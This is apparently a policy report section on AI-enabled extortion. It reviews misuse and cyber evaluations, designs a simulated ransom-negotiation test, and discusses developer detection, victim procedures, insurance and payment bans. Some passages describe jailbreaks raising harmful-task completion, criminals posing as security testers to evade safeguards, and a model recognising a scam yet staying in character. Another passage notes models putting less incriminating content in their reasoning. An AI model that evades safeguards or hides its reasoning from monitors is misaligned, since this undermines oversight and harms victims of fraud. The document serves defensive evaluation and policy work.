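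Some of the harm can't sensibly be measured in money. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. The attackers also claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Neither the passengers nor the householders would have had a say in whether to pay. For attacks like these, an assessor should list the number of people exposed and the services interrupted alongside the estimate of income, without converting them into dollars.

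## Designing evaluations that would detect the capability

No published test appears to cover profiling victims, setting ransoms and negotiating payment together. Existing tests measure whether a model refuses harmful work, whether it can talk someone into paying, or whether it can break into a network. Even scores on all of these tests would not show how much a model could earn from extortion.

### Refusal tests

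Refusal tests give a model harmful tasks and count how often it declines. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 such tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An agent works through each task with simulated tools, such as a fake email program, and earns points for the steps it gets right.

Each harmful task is paired with a harmless one. In one pair, the agent has to order a forged passport in the harmful task and report a lost passport to a consulate in the harmless one. Comparing the scores helps to distinguish refusal from inability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85 per cent of the harmful tasks and scored only 13.5 per cent. A known technique for overcoming refusals raised its score to 69 per cent. On the tasks it no longer refused, it scored 82 per cent, the same as on the harmless tasks, so its low first score was poor evidence about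 its ability.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively easy and do not present them as a measure of complete crimes. If a study excludes models that refuse, it also fails to measure their ability. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they declined at the first turn, so it does not show how well they would have run a scam.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested models as advisers to fraudsters. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put 12 prompts to each of 14 models, covering six stages of a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. They graded the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a nearly automatic tool), with 4 or more meaning ready-to-use material. Overall, 5.6 per cent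 of replies scored 4 or more, compared with 22.5 per cent of those from models altered to remove their refusals. The prompts stayed the same whatever the model replied, and there was no victim to persuade.

### Tests with someone to persuade

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) describes two developers' tests of persuasion. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another that has just received $100. The scores are the share of conversations that end in a payment and the amount paid. In Google DeepMind's Money Talks, a model also tries to obtain money through persuasion.

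Squire's own test uses a common fraud on buy-and-sell sites. The seller offers an item for free, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with a copy of the same model as the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, and the whole experiment cost at most $18.

Counting only refusals would have been misleading for several of these models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never refused, but in all 30 conversations with a suspicious buyer it agreed to take payment only on delivery, so the buyer lost nothing. With more trusting buyers it usually took the money, including in 65 conversations where it had recognised the scam. A fraud or extortion test should record both whether the model refuses and what happens to the victim's money.

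A delivery scam has a fixed price and no threat. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no earlier study that specifically examined coercion between AI agents. When they had agents coerce each other in negotiations over a meeting time, failed negotiations largely cancelled the gains from coercion.

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 simulated crimes, including kidnapping and data theft, in which guards and police react and can arrest the agent's team. Five people tried the tasks and together solved 19, which gives a human comparison that many misuse tests lack. The main measures are success, failure and unnecessary violence, and none of them records the size of a ransom.

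### The institute's hardest network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. It has stronger security than an earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

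The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can compromise a well-built network without human help, but it does not show that a criminal using the public version could do the same to a company with people watching for intruders.

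Models have improved quickly on these tests. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a test on a smaller, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Models still have some room to improve on tests that use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. An extortion test would also need difficult cases in reserve, or it could become too easy within months.

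For extortion, the Zero Energy result bears mainly on the share of targeted organisations that an agent could breach.

| Test | The model's job | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carry out a short harmful task with simulated tools | Completing the steps |
| Mai and colleagues | Advise a fraudster in reply to fixed prompts | Usable material, or better information than a web search gives |
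| MakeMePay | Persuade another model to hand over money | Share of conversations with a payment, and the amount |
| Squire | Play a dishonest seller | The buyer pays in advance |
| VirtualCrime | Direct a simulated crime against guards and police | Reaching the objective without capture |
| Zero Energy | Break into a simulated company | Compromising the network |

Raz and colleagues did not test whether their ransomware prototype could set or negotiate a ransom. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulates 28 kinds of fraud by groups of agents, but not extortion. None of these tests requires a model to work out what a particular victim would pay and then try to collect it.

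### A safe test of the missing stages

Testers can study these stages without a real victim by extending the pricing test described earlier to a set of invented companies like Harrow Freight. Each company would have synthetic files and a reservation price hidden from whoever plays the extortionist. Some should have a reservation price of zero because they have good backups or a rule against paying. Testers can adjust the mix, aiming for a skilled human negotiator to collect from about a quarter of the companies, slightly more than the payment rate among Coveware's clients.

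The files should contain clues to the limit but not reveal it. Harrow's files might show its cash, its insurance cover and what each day without its dispatch system costs, while only the person playing Harrow knows that its backups failed a test last week. Even someone who interpreted the files perfectly would then be unsure of the limit. Experienced accountants could estimate the limits from the same files, to show how accurate an estimate can realistically be.

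Incident responders, lawyers and finance directors play the victims. They give informed consent, know that the extortion is simulated and can stop at any time, but they don't know whether a person or an agent is writing to them. Their bonus depends on how much their company loses, whether from paying the ransom or from refusing. If Harrow's limit is $60,000, a player who pays $70,000 earns less than one who refuses. Without this rule, players would have little reason to respect the limit.

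Both sides submit offers through a form, so nobody has to interpret a conversation to find out what they agreed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* separates binding offers from messages in the same way. The form also allows a restricted version of the test, in which the software displays the consequences of refusing in neutral words and the agent controls only the figures and their timing. This version produces no reusable threats. Comparing it with the full version would show how much of the agent's income depends on its wording.

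The test runs on computers with no internet access, using play money and accounts that exist only within the test, so no message can reach anyone outside it. These precautions matter with current agents. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine cyber test, and in October 2026 it described changes it had made to secure its evaluations.

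### Comparisons and measures

Four kinds of extortionist should face the same set of companies, with the same files and the same time limit:

- a human negotiator without AI
- a fixed script, with standard messages and a mechanical rule for prices
- a person with AI help
- an agent alone.

Comparing the agent with a script matters because much real ransom correspondence is routine. If the agent earns no more than the script, the language model adds little to the negotiation. Comparing the agent with a human negotiator shows whether a gang could replace that person. The testers should recruit both novices and experienced negotiators and measure each group separately, with and without AI help, because an average over everyone could hide a large gain for novices.

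Evaluators can also separate pricing from bargaining by telling the agent the victim's true limit in some cases. If the agent's income hardly rises, better profiling would help it little. The models in the car-sale experiment likewise gained little from learning what the other side cared about.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example for Harrow, with a limit of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the estimated reservation price | (Estimate − limit) ÷ limit | An estimate of $75,000 is 25% too high |
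| Payment rate | Payers ÷ all cases, including victims who never reply | Harrow counts as one case, whether or not it pays |
| Settlement as a share of the limit | Settlement ÷ limit, among payers | A settlement of $45,000 is 75% |
| Consistency over days | Contradictions per case | Two different dates for one deadline count as one |
| Cost per case | Model use plus human time, including failed runs | $20 of model use and $20 of supervision make $40 |

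The error formula would divide by zero for a company with a limit of zero, so the testers should record separately whether the agent recognised that the company would not pay.

Payment rate alone can mislead. Suppose every company that pays would pay at most $60,000. A human negotiator who collects from 25 per cent of victims, at 80 per cent of that limit, earns $12,000 per case on average. An agent that collects from 35 per cent, at 60 per cent of the limit, earns $12,600. The agent's payment rate is 40 per cent higher than the human's, but its income is only 5 per cent higher.

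A test of consistency needs talks that last a week or two, with long silences and questions about earlier statements. Software can flag possible contradictions, but people who don't know which extortionist wrote the messages should check a sample. Squire had a person label 100 conversations this way and found 92 per cent agreement with the automatic labels. Some of the disagreements revealed gaps in the labelling rules.

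Cost figures should cover every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50, less than a third of the median, so quoting only that run would make an attack look much cheaper than it usually is.

### The number of cases

Suppose the human negotiator's payment rate is 25 per cent and the agent's is 35 per cent. Testers usually want 80 per cent power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

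n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two payment rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. This gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325. The standard test for comparing two rates needs slightly more, about 330 per group, so the four groups together need about 1,320 negotiations.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more cases. A rise from 25 to 30 per cent needs about 1,250 cases per group, while a rise from 25 to 50 per cent needs fewer than 60. With only 100 cases per group, the test would miss a rise from 25 to 35 per cent about two times in three. Zero Energy needed only a dozen runs because all 12 succeeded, which makes a true success rate below about 74 per cent unlikely.

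One professional could play several companies, but those cases would not be independent, because a stubborn player tends to refuse every time. If each player handles five cases and the correlation between them is 0.2, each group needs 80 per cent more cases, which brings the total to nearly 600 cases and about 120 players per group. The requirement falls again if each player faces all four kinds of extortionist, because a stubborn player then lowers the payment rate for all four.

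The pricing test takes far fewer resources, because an agent and a human analyst can estimate the same companies' limits without anyone playing the victim. If the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, about 130 companies are enough to detect an average difference of 10 points.

Evaluators could run thousands of negotiations for very little money by having models play the victims. These runs would help them find faults in the test and choose between versions of an agent, but any claim about payment rates should be based on results from human participants.

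### What could make the results misleading

Simulated victims may be far too compliant. In the delivery scam, three of Squire's four kinds of buyer paid in 87 to 92 per cent of the conversations in which the model complied, while the suspicious kind paid in 21 per cent. The overall payment rate therefore depended heavily on how many suspicious buyers the experiment included. Before relying on simulated victims, testers should have them play companies that professionals have already played. If the models pay in 70 per cent of cases and the professionals paid in 25 per cent of the same cases, the models are not a usable substitute.

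People role-playing victims can judge like professionals, but they don't fear losing their company or exposing their patients' records, so the payment rate in the test doesn't predict how often real victims would pay. Comparisons between extortionists are safer, because that fear is missing from every group. They would still mislead if an agent were unusually good or bad at exploiting fear.

The testers can at least check that players respond to their company's situation. In the Dutch attacks, victims who could recover from backups were much less likely to pay. If players with good backups pay as often as everyone else, they are not making the decision the test is meant to study. According to the simulated experts consulted by Murray and colleagues, a victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies matter much more than how well the attacker communicates. The testers could check this claim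 by varying both the companies and the extortionists.

The negotiation logs that Cerutti and colleagues and Castaño and colleagues studied are public, so a model may have seen them during training. Knowing how such talks usually go would also help a criminal's agent, but remembering how one particular case ended would not. Testers should therefore invent new companies and keep them private, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with 30 per cent of their tasks.

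A capable model can look harmless if it refuses the task, so evaluators should test each model both in its public version, with safeguards on, and in a version without safeguards. The developer supplies the second version for use in the closed environment, as for Zero Energy. Evaluators can also run a harmless version of the task, with the same files and figures, in which the negotiator is collecting a disputed commercial debt. A model that refuses the extortion task but does very well on the harmless one probably has most of the necessary skill, although the harmless task can't test how it would handle a threat.

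Models may also notice that the situation is staged. Some sellers in Squire's experiment treated the exchange as role play and went ahead for that reason. This makes it hard to say how often a model would cooperate with a real criminal, but it matters less when the aim is to measure how well the model can do the job.

### Results that should trigger stronger safeguards

Existing thresholds for cyber risk concentrate on breaking in. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. A model well below that level could still be good at pricing and negotiation, and an operator could buy access from a broker. Extortion therefore needs its own thresholds, such as these:

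| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent clearly earns no more per case than the fixed script | No extra safeguards for negotiation; repeat the test on each major new model |
| Novices with AI help earn as much as experienced negotiators without it | Stronger account checks and misuse monitoring before release |
| The agent alone earns at least 90% of what the human negotiator earns, at a tenth of the cost or less | The same, and no release until tests show that the safeguards hold |
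| The public version reaches either of the two levels above with its safeguards on | Restrict the model until the developer has fixed the failure |

The exact figures are a matter of judgement. The 90 per cent level allows for an agent that negotiates slightly worse than a person, because a large fall in cost would still make many smaller victims worth extorting.

A small test must not count as proof of safety. Suppose the script collects from 10 of 40 victims and the agent from 12 of 40. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the agent doing about 15 points worse than the script to about 25 points better, so the agent could plausibly have doubled the payment rate. Testers should therefore clear a model only when the upper end of the interval is below the threshold.

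Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it, so the version without safeguards is the one that matters. A result in either of the middle two rows should be enough to stop the release of the weights. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. Defenders would therefore have only a few months after a worrying result on a closed model before an open-weight one might match it.

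### What to publish

Testers should publish the design, the number of cases, each group's results with uncertainty, the costs and the general kinds of failure. They should withhold the prompts, the agent's construction, any transcripts that contain threats and the companies' files. They should also withhold any finding about which arguments made victims pay or which documents best predicted the limit, because it would give criminals a method for setting ransoms and pressuring real victims.

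Mai and colleagues withheld details of how AI could help at each stage of a fraud, for security reasons, while Squire released all the prompts so that others could repeat the experiment. Openness is easier to defend for a $70 delivery scam that needs no special skill than for extortion. A government institute or another independent tester could repeat an extortion evaluation under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it got the same results.

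## What AI developers can detect and block

An AI developer can see parts of an extortionist's work that hardly anyone else sees, such as sorting stolen files and deciding what to demand. In most published cases, the developer stepped in only after the theft. That is too late to protect the data but may be early enough to disrupt the extortion, because a break-in can take a few hours while negotiations can last for weeks.

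### The signals at each stage

| Stage | What a developer might see | Legitimate work that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Someone sorting another organisation's internal files by how sensitive they are | Incident responders finding out what thieves took; security testers showing a client what is exposed |
| Pricing | Someone estimating from accounts and insurance papers how much an organisation could pay | Ransom negotiators advising a victim; debt collectors assessing a debtor |
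| Negotiating | Messages that link a payment to a deadline and to harm if it does not arrive | Ransom negotiators preparing replies; debt collectors warning of court action |

Any one of these signals is probably far more common in honest work than in extortion, but when one account is used to enter a network, sort the files and then calculate a demand from them, the combination is stronger evidence of extortion. A security tester breaks into a client's network but has no reason to work out what the client would pay to keep its files private. A debt collector estimates what someone can pay, but not from stolen payroll records.

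A job title doesn't prove that a negotiator is honest. Angelo Martino worked for a genuine negotiation company while selling its clients' secrets to criminals, and a check of his employer would have found nothing wrong.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal is the earliest safeguard because it stops the work before the model produces anything useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests concern hacking, so they are weak evidence about whether a model would refuse to price a ransom, a request that could easily resemble credit analysis.

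A model may also be unable to identify what its work is for. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the company made its money. In a few sampled conversations, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A ransom negotiation is easier to recognise because it usually contains a threat, whereas profiling and pricing may not.

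Classifiers are separate programs that check a model's conversations for signs of misuse. Some of OpenAI's examine the model's internal activity as well as its text. After the GTG-2002 attacks, in which the criminal posed as an authorised security tester, Anthropic banned the accounts, gave technical indicators of the attacks to partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and another detection method. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates later used Claude. Their attacks show that the safeguards still had gaps, but they don't show how many other extortionists the new measures stopped.

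A model's written reasoning can give a classifier further evidence of misuse, but it may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI was studying models that act against their instructions rather than criminal users, but a misuse classifier that relied on the same reasoning could also have less evidence.

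### Why most flagged users may be innocent

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a million active accounts in a month and 50 of them belong to extortionists. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of those 50 accounts and 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 45 extortionists and about 1,000 innocent users, so roughly 96 per cent of the flagged accounts are innocent.

In general, the share of flagged accounts that belong to extortionists is

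sb / [sb + f(1 − b)],

where b is the share of all accounts that belong to extortionists, s is the share of extortionists the classifier flags and f is the share of innocent users it flags. Here b is 0.00005, which gives 4.3 per cent. Catching all 50 extortionists would raise this only to 4.8 per cent. Reducing the false alarms to 0.01 per cent of innocent users would raise it to 31 per cent.

The classifier may also flag some groups of innocent users far more often than the average. Suppose 2,000 of the accounts belong to incident responders, ransom negotiators, debt collectors and security testers, and 400 of the false alarms are for these accounts. The classifier then flags one in five of these professionals every month, although its false alarm rate over all innocent users is still 0.1 per cent. If each flag led to an automatic ban, a negotiator could lose access in the middle of a client's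 case.

The same classifier could still be good enough to choose accounts for human review. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the 1,045 flagged accounts would take about 350 hours, enough work for roughly two full-time reviewers. They would have to get to each account quickly, because the GTG-2002 ransom notes gave victims only 48 to 72 hours.

While a review is under way, the developer can take steps that are easy to reverse. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This inconveniences innocent users, but a mistaken ban could harm them much more.

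### Restricting access, banning accounts and sharing evidence

Developers can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for users they have vetted. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

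Some evidence from biology suggests that restrictions reduce what misusers gain from AI models. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk research on its stronger models, so a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Similar restrictions would probably hinder extortionists' hacking more than their negotiating, because small models can already search stolen emails and much ransom correspondence is routine.

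A ban immediately stops activity on an account, but the account's owner can return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. An extortionist might also open a new account or switch to another model, although an interruption during several negotiations could cost them payments.

Bans can also harm victims. If an agent at level 3 handles both the negotiation and the decryption keys, cutting it off could leave a company that has just paid unable to decrypt its data. Developers should preserve the account's records and check them for anything that could help victims recover. If the first JADEPUFFER agent ran on a developer's servers and the developer kept the conversation, that record might still contain the lost encryption key.

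In the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims. Developers can also use information from outside their own systems. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company connected ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups after seeing the users post evidence of their work on Telegram.

For extortion, the best leads could come from ransom notes. A note usually gives a contact address, and if the victim's investigators shared it, developers could search their records for it. An incident responder who asked a model about the note would also match, but only after the victim had received it. An account where the address appeared before then would be a much stronger lead than one whose messages merely resembled extortion. Developers would need to be more careful with payment addresses, because the one in the first JADEPUFFER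 note also appears in Bitcoin's developer documentation and would match many innocent programmers.

### How late detection has come

Anthropic's published cases show how far an operation could get before the company stopped it.

| Operation | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | Attacks on potentially 17 or more organisations in about a month, with ransom notes delivered |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | More than a terabyte stolen from one company and posted online to force payment |
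| GTG-50020 | About 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim and a payment of at least $1.5 million sought |
| GTG-50029, a politically motivated hacker | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets and stolen data prepared for a leak site |

The table probably overstates how long detection usually takes, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and an attack stopped on the first day is rarely notable. Faster review would still not have prevented every theft. In one breach, the ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours. To prevent a theft like that, a safeguard has to act while the agent is working.

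Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence both from Google's Gemini models and from investigations at attacked organisations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In May 2026 Google reported that it had discovered an attacker's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed AI had helped to develop the exploit. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks the discovery may have prevented that. Google also uses classifiers, protections within the model and account bans against misuse of Gemini.

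SecurityBrief describes two extortion cases from Google's September 2026 research. In one, which Mandiant investigated, thieves took drug research and a private AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. In the other, thieves stole source code and prompts from a company that generates media with AI. These cases are evidence that AI systems have become worth stealing, but not that agents carried out the extortion.

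OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to trick young men in Indonesia. The network combined an automated chatbot with prompts that people typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned its accounts. Like extortion, romance scams depend on long conversations that end in a payment, so some of the same monitoring might help against extortion.

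In Microsoft's best-known case, outsiders used stolen customer keys to generate illicit content. The company discovered this in late July 2024 and sued ten people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group, which it calls Storm-2139, also resold the access. The content included sexual images of celebrities, and the case did not involve ransom demands.

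### Stolen keys and divided work

An access key is a string of characters that a customer's software uses like a password to reach an AI model. Anthropic says that a criminal who steals one can sell it or use the model for free, and can hide because the activity appears under the customer's name. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, in attacks that included compromising a French retail chain. GTG-50029 ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys.

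Stolen API keys weaken several safeguards at once. Identity checks don't help because the developer checked the real customer rather than the thief, and a clean account history only reflects that customer's past use. A ban would punish the victim of the theft, so the right response is usually to cancel the key and warn its owner.

The developer can still look for a change in how a key is used. If a retailer's key has only been used to answer questions about deliveries and is suddenly used to analyse another company's insurance policy, something is probably wrong. The customer may notice sooner, from an unexpected bill. Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. Setting spending limits and promptly cancelling unused keys would also reduce what a thief could do.

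Extortion is also harder to detect when a group divides the work among models from different developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same group may use different models at different points in an operation. One developer might then see someone summarising contracts and another might see someone drafting firm letters about a payment, but neither would see the combination that makes extortion recognisable.

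Developers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. Anthropic did so in the dating-app case, where the company behind the app used other developers' models for images and suggested replies. But developers have to suspect an account before they can share anything useful about it, and handing over every customer's conversations would be a serious breach of privacy.

A company whose tool works with several models may see more of a user's activity than any of the models' developers. The company behind a coding assistant such as Cursor, which the Aurora affiliate used, can look for suspicious combinations even when a user switches between models.

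### Models that no developer can watch

None of these safeguards works on an open-weight model running on an extortionist's own computer, because the developer has no account to ban and no conversations to check. Anthropic faced a similar limit when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on local models, so the ban interrupted its development but not its use.

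Stronger safeguards on closed models could therefore push some extortionists towards open-weight ones. Those models are less capable, but perhaps not by much for the stages after the theft. Training one model on another's answers may narrow the gap further. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a huge scale and train its own Qwen models. It warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

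Other companies can still act, because many extortionists will rely on outside services. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which a lone criminal is more likely to rent than buy. The hosting company then has an account and a payment record, and can switch the machine off. Criminal AI tools sold as private can also depend on mainstream providers. Security Affairs reports that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom-built model for crime, ran on a mix of commercial and open-source tools.

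Hosting companies often can't see what a customer's model writes, for good privacy reasons, so they would depend mostly on reports from victims, police and other companies. A small model may be enough for routine correspondence, and it can run on a laptop without a hosting company.

An extortionist still has to communicate with the victim. An email provider can close the inbox named in a ransom note, and a hosting company can remove a leak site, regardless of which model wrote the messages. Closing an inbox could cut off a victim who is waiting for a decryption key, so the provider should first ask the police or the victim's negotiator whether anyone still needs the inbox.

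## What victims, insurers and governments can do to reduce payments

Preventing a breach helps most because it avoids both the ransom and the recovery costs. Later measures can lower the chance that a victim pays, the size of the settlement or the share of it that criminals keep.

### Before an attack

Early warnings can prevent breaches or reveal them before the extortion starts. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned organisations of possible attacks more than 4,400 times in the year to June 2026, almost 80 per cent more than the year before, according to *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026). One alert, about flaws in web hosting software, went to 340 organisations and uncovered more than 60 confirmed incidents. AI agents make such warnings less effective by leaving organisations less time to act, only hours in one of the ShinyHunters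 cases.

Holding less sensitive data limits what an intruder can threaten to publish. Harrow Freight, the invented haulage company, might delete the bank details of drivers who left years ago once it has no legal reason to keep them. Deletion is more worthwhile against AI agents, which can find an old spreadsheet that a human intruder would have missed. It also protects the former drivers if Harrow refuses to pay.

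Financial papers need separate protection because they help an extortionist decide how much to demand. Harrow could keep its insurance policy, cash forecasts and board papers in a system that ordinary staff accounts can't open, with a copy of the policy at its broker. This also matters more when AI agents read the stolen files. Separate storage can't hide everything, since many companies publish accounts that give a rough idea of what they can afford.

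The Dutch cases suggest that backups strongly reduce the chance that a victim pays for a key. They only help if they work, so Harrow should restore its whole dispatch system from them at least once and time the process. An agent inside the network might find and delete connected backups faster than a person would, so one copy should be offline or impossible to alter. An offline copy is no less useful when the attacker is an agent, but no backup helps against data-only extortion.

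### When a demand arrives

A victim often can't tell whether a person or an agent is writing, and the safest procedure is much the same for both. One person, usually a director, should take legal advice and then decide whether to pay. Someone else, who has no authority to agree a price, should write the messages, so that a tired employee can't make a concession at night. Other staff should pass on any message they receive without answering it.

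The people handling the response should talk by phone or through new accounts outside the compromised network. If Harrow's directors agreed by company email to pay up to $45,000, an agent still reading the mailbox would have the figure within minutes.

Harrow should also verify any claim of theft. It can ask for a list of the stolen files, choose several and request copies. It can then compare the copies with its originals, since a model can write a convincing fake payroll record. A genuine sample proves only that the extortionist has that file, and human gangs such as Conti have exaggerated how much they took. A lack of evidence in Harrow's network logs doesn't disprove the claim, because an intruder may have deleted the evidence.

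If the files are encrypted, the victim should choose files from several systems for the decryption test, because a tool that works on one may fail on another.

An agent may have invented its deadline, but it could also be more rigid than a human gang's. If the operator has set the agent to publish automatically on Friday, Harrow may have nobody to ask for more time. Harrow should therefore prepare for publication by warning the affected employees and alerting its lawyers, but it should not treat the date as a reason to pay.

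An agent can answer at any hour and send dozens of messages overnight, but Harrow can reply just once a day, at a time it chooses. It can also keep every message in a single log with its arrival time. The log makes contradictions easier to spot, such as two accounts of what the agent stole, and investigators may later use it to work out whether a person was involved. Stalling still gives the victim time to restore its systems, but it no longer makes much work for the extortionist.

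Experiments show that planted instructions can sometimes trick an agent, but trying this is risky for victims when the agent holds the only copy of the decryption key or can publish the stolen files. Victims can make better use of evidence that an agent is involved by giving it to investigators, who may be able to connect the agent's contact address to an AI developer's records.

### Small organisations and individuals

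A small business without a professional negotiator can still follow most of this procedure. The owner can ask someone outside the business, such as an accountant or a lawyer, to read the messages and question any decision to pay. The owner should also report the attack to the police early, because they may know the group or have a decryption key. No More Ransom, a project that Europol and the Dutch police set up with security companies, offers free decryption tools for some kinds of ransomware.

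Government help for victims is growing, at least in the UK. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) promises £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use the NCSC's expert services. Businesses that report an attack to the police can get support from specialist cyber officers. This help will matter more if agents make small victims worth pursuing, since few of them could afford a negotiator, and the fee might exceed the ransom.

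Police generally advise people threatened with the release of intimate images to stop replying, not to pay, to keep the messages and to report the account. Payment often leads to another demand, and an agent can keep asking at almost no cost. A message full of personal details doesn't prove that the sender has any images, because a model can assemble those details from old data leaks.

Telling someone is especially important for children, given the suicides linked to sexual extortion. Take It Down, a free service from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, helps remove sexual images of people who were under 18 when the images were made. Platforms can also cut off an extortionist's contact with many people at once, so their reporting systems become more valuable as extortionists contact more people.

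### Insurance terms

Insurance can reduce the number of payments or increase their size, depending on the terms. An insurer can require tested backups before it offers cover, and can require victims to get its consent and use an approved negotiator before paying. But a policy that covers the whole ransom gives the victim little reason to hold out for a lower price. If the policy covers half, the victim saves 50 cents of its own money for every dollar it negotiates off the ransom.

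France uses insurance to encourage businesses to report cyberattacks quickly, which gives the police evidence early. Under a 2023 law, a business can claim on its insurance for losses from a cyberattack only if it files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it.

Insurers may become more useful as agents spread, because they see many cases and can learn which extortionists deliver working keys. A company facing an unknown agent has no such record. Very small businesses benefit less because they are less likely to be insured. The advantage also depends on clients keeping their policy documents where intruders can't find them, since insured victims in the Dutch data paid more.

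### Reporting rules and payment bans

On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. It plans to enact the ban through the National Security Bill. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* notes that none of the requirements is in force and that it is still unclear which internet and cloud companies the ban will cover.

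The plan is weaker than an earlier version. Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes three original proposals: the targeted ban, mandatory reporting and a "payment prevention regime". Under that regime, victims outside the ban would have told officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that breached sanctions. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new announcement doesn't mention the regime. Victims will have to disclose payments only after making them, which may help police trace the money but is too late to block the payment.

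| Place | Who must comply | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Public bodies and critical infrastructure operators | No ransom payments | Planned |
| UK | Medium and large organisations | Report an attack within 72 hours of discovery, and again after 28 days | Planned |
| UK | Organisations outside the ban that pay | Notify the government within 24 hours of payment | Planned |
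| Australia | Businesses with yearly turnover above A$3 million, and certain critical infrastructure operators | Report a payment within 72 hours | In force |
| US, federal | Critical infrastructure organisations covered by the final rule | Report an incident within 72 hours and a payment within 24 hours | Final rule under White House review |
| North Carolina | State agencies and local government | No payment to, or communication with, attackers who encrypt data for ransom | In force |
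| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | No payment or other compliance with a ransom demand | In force |

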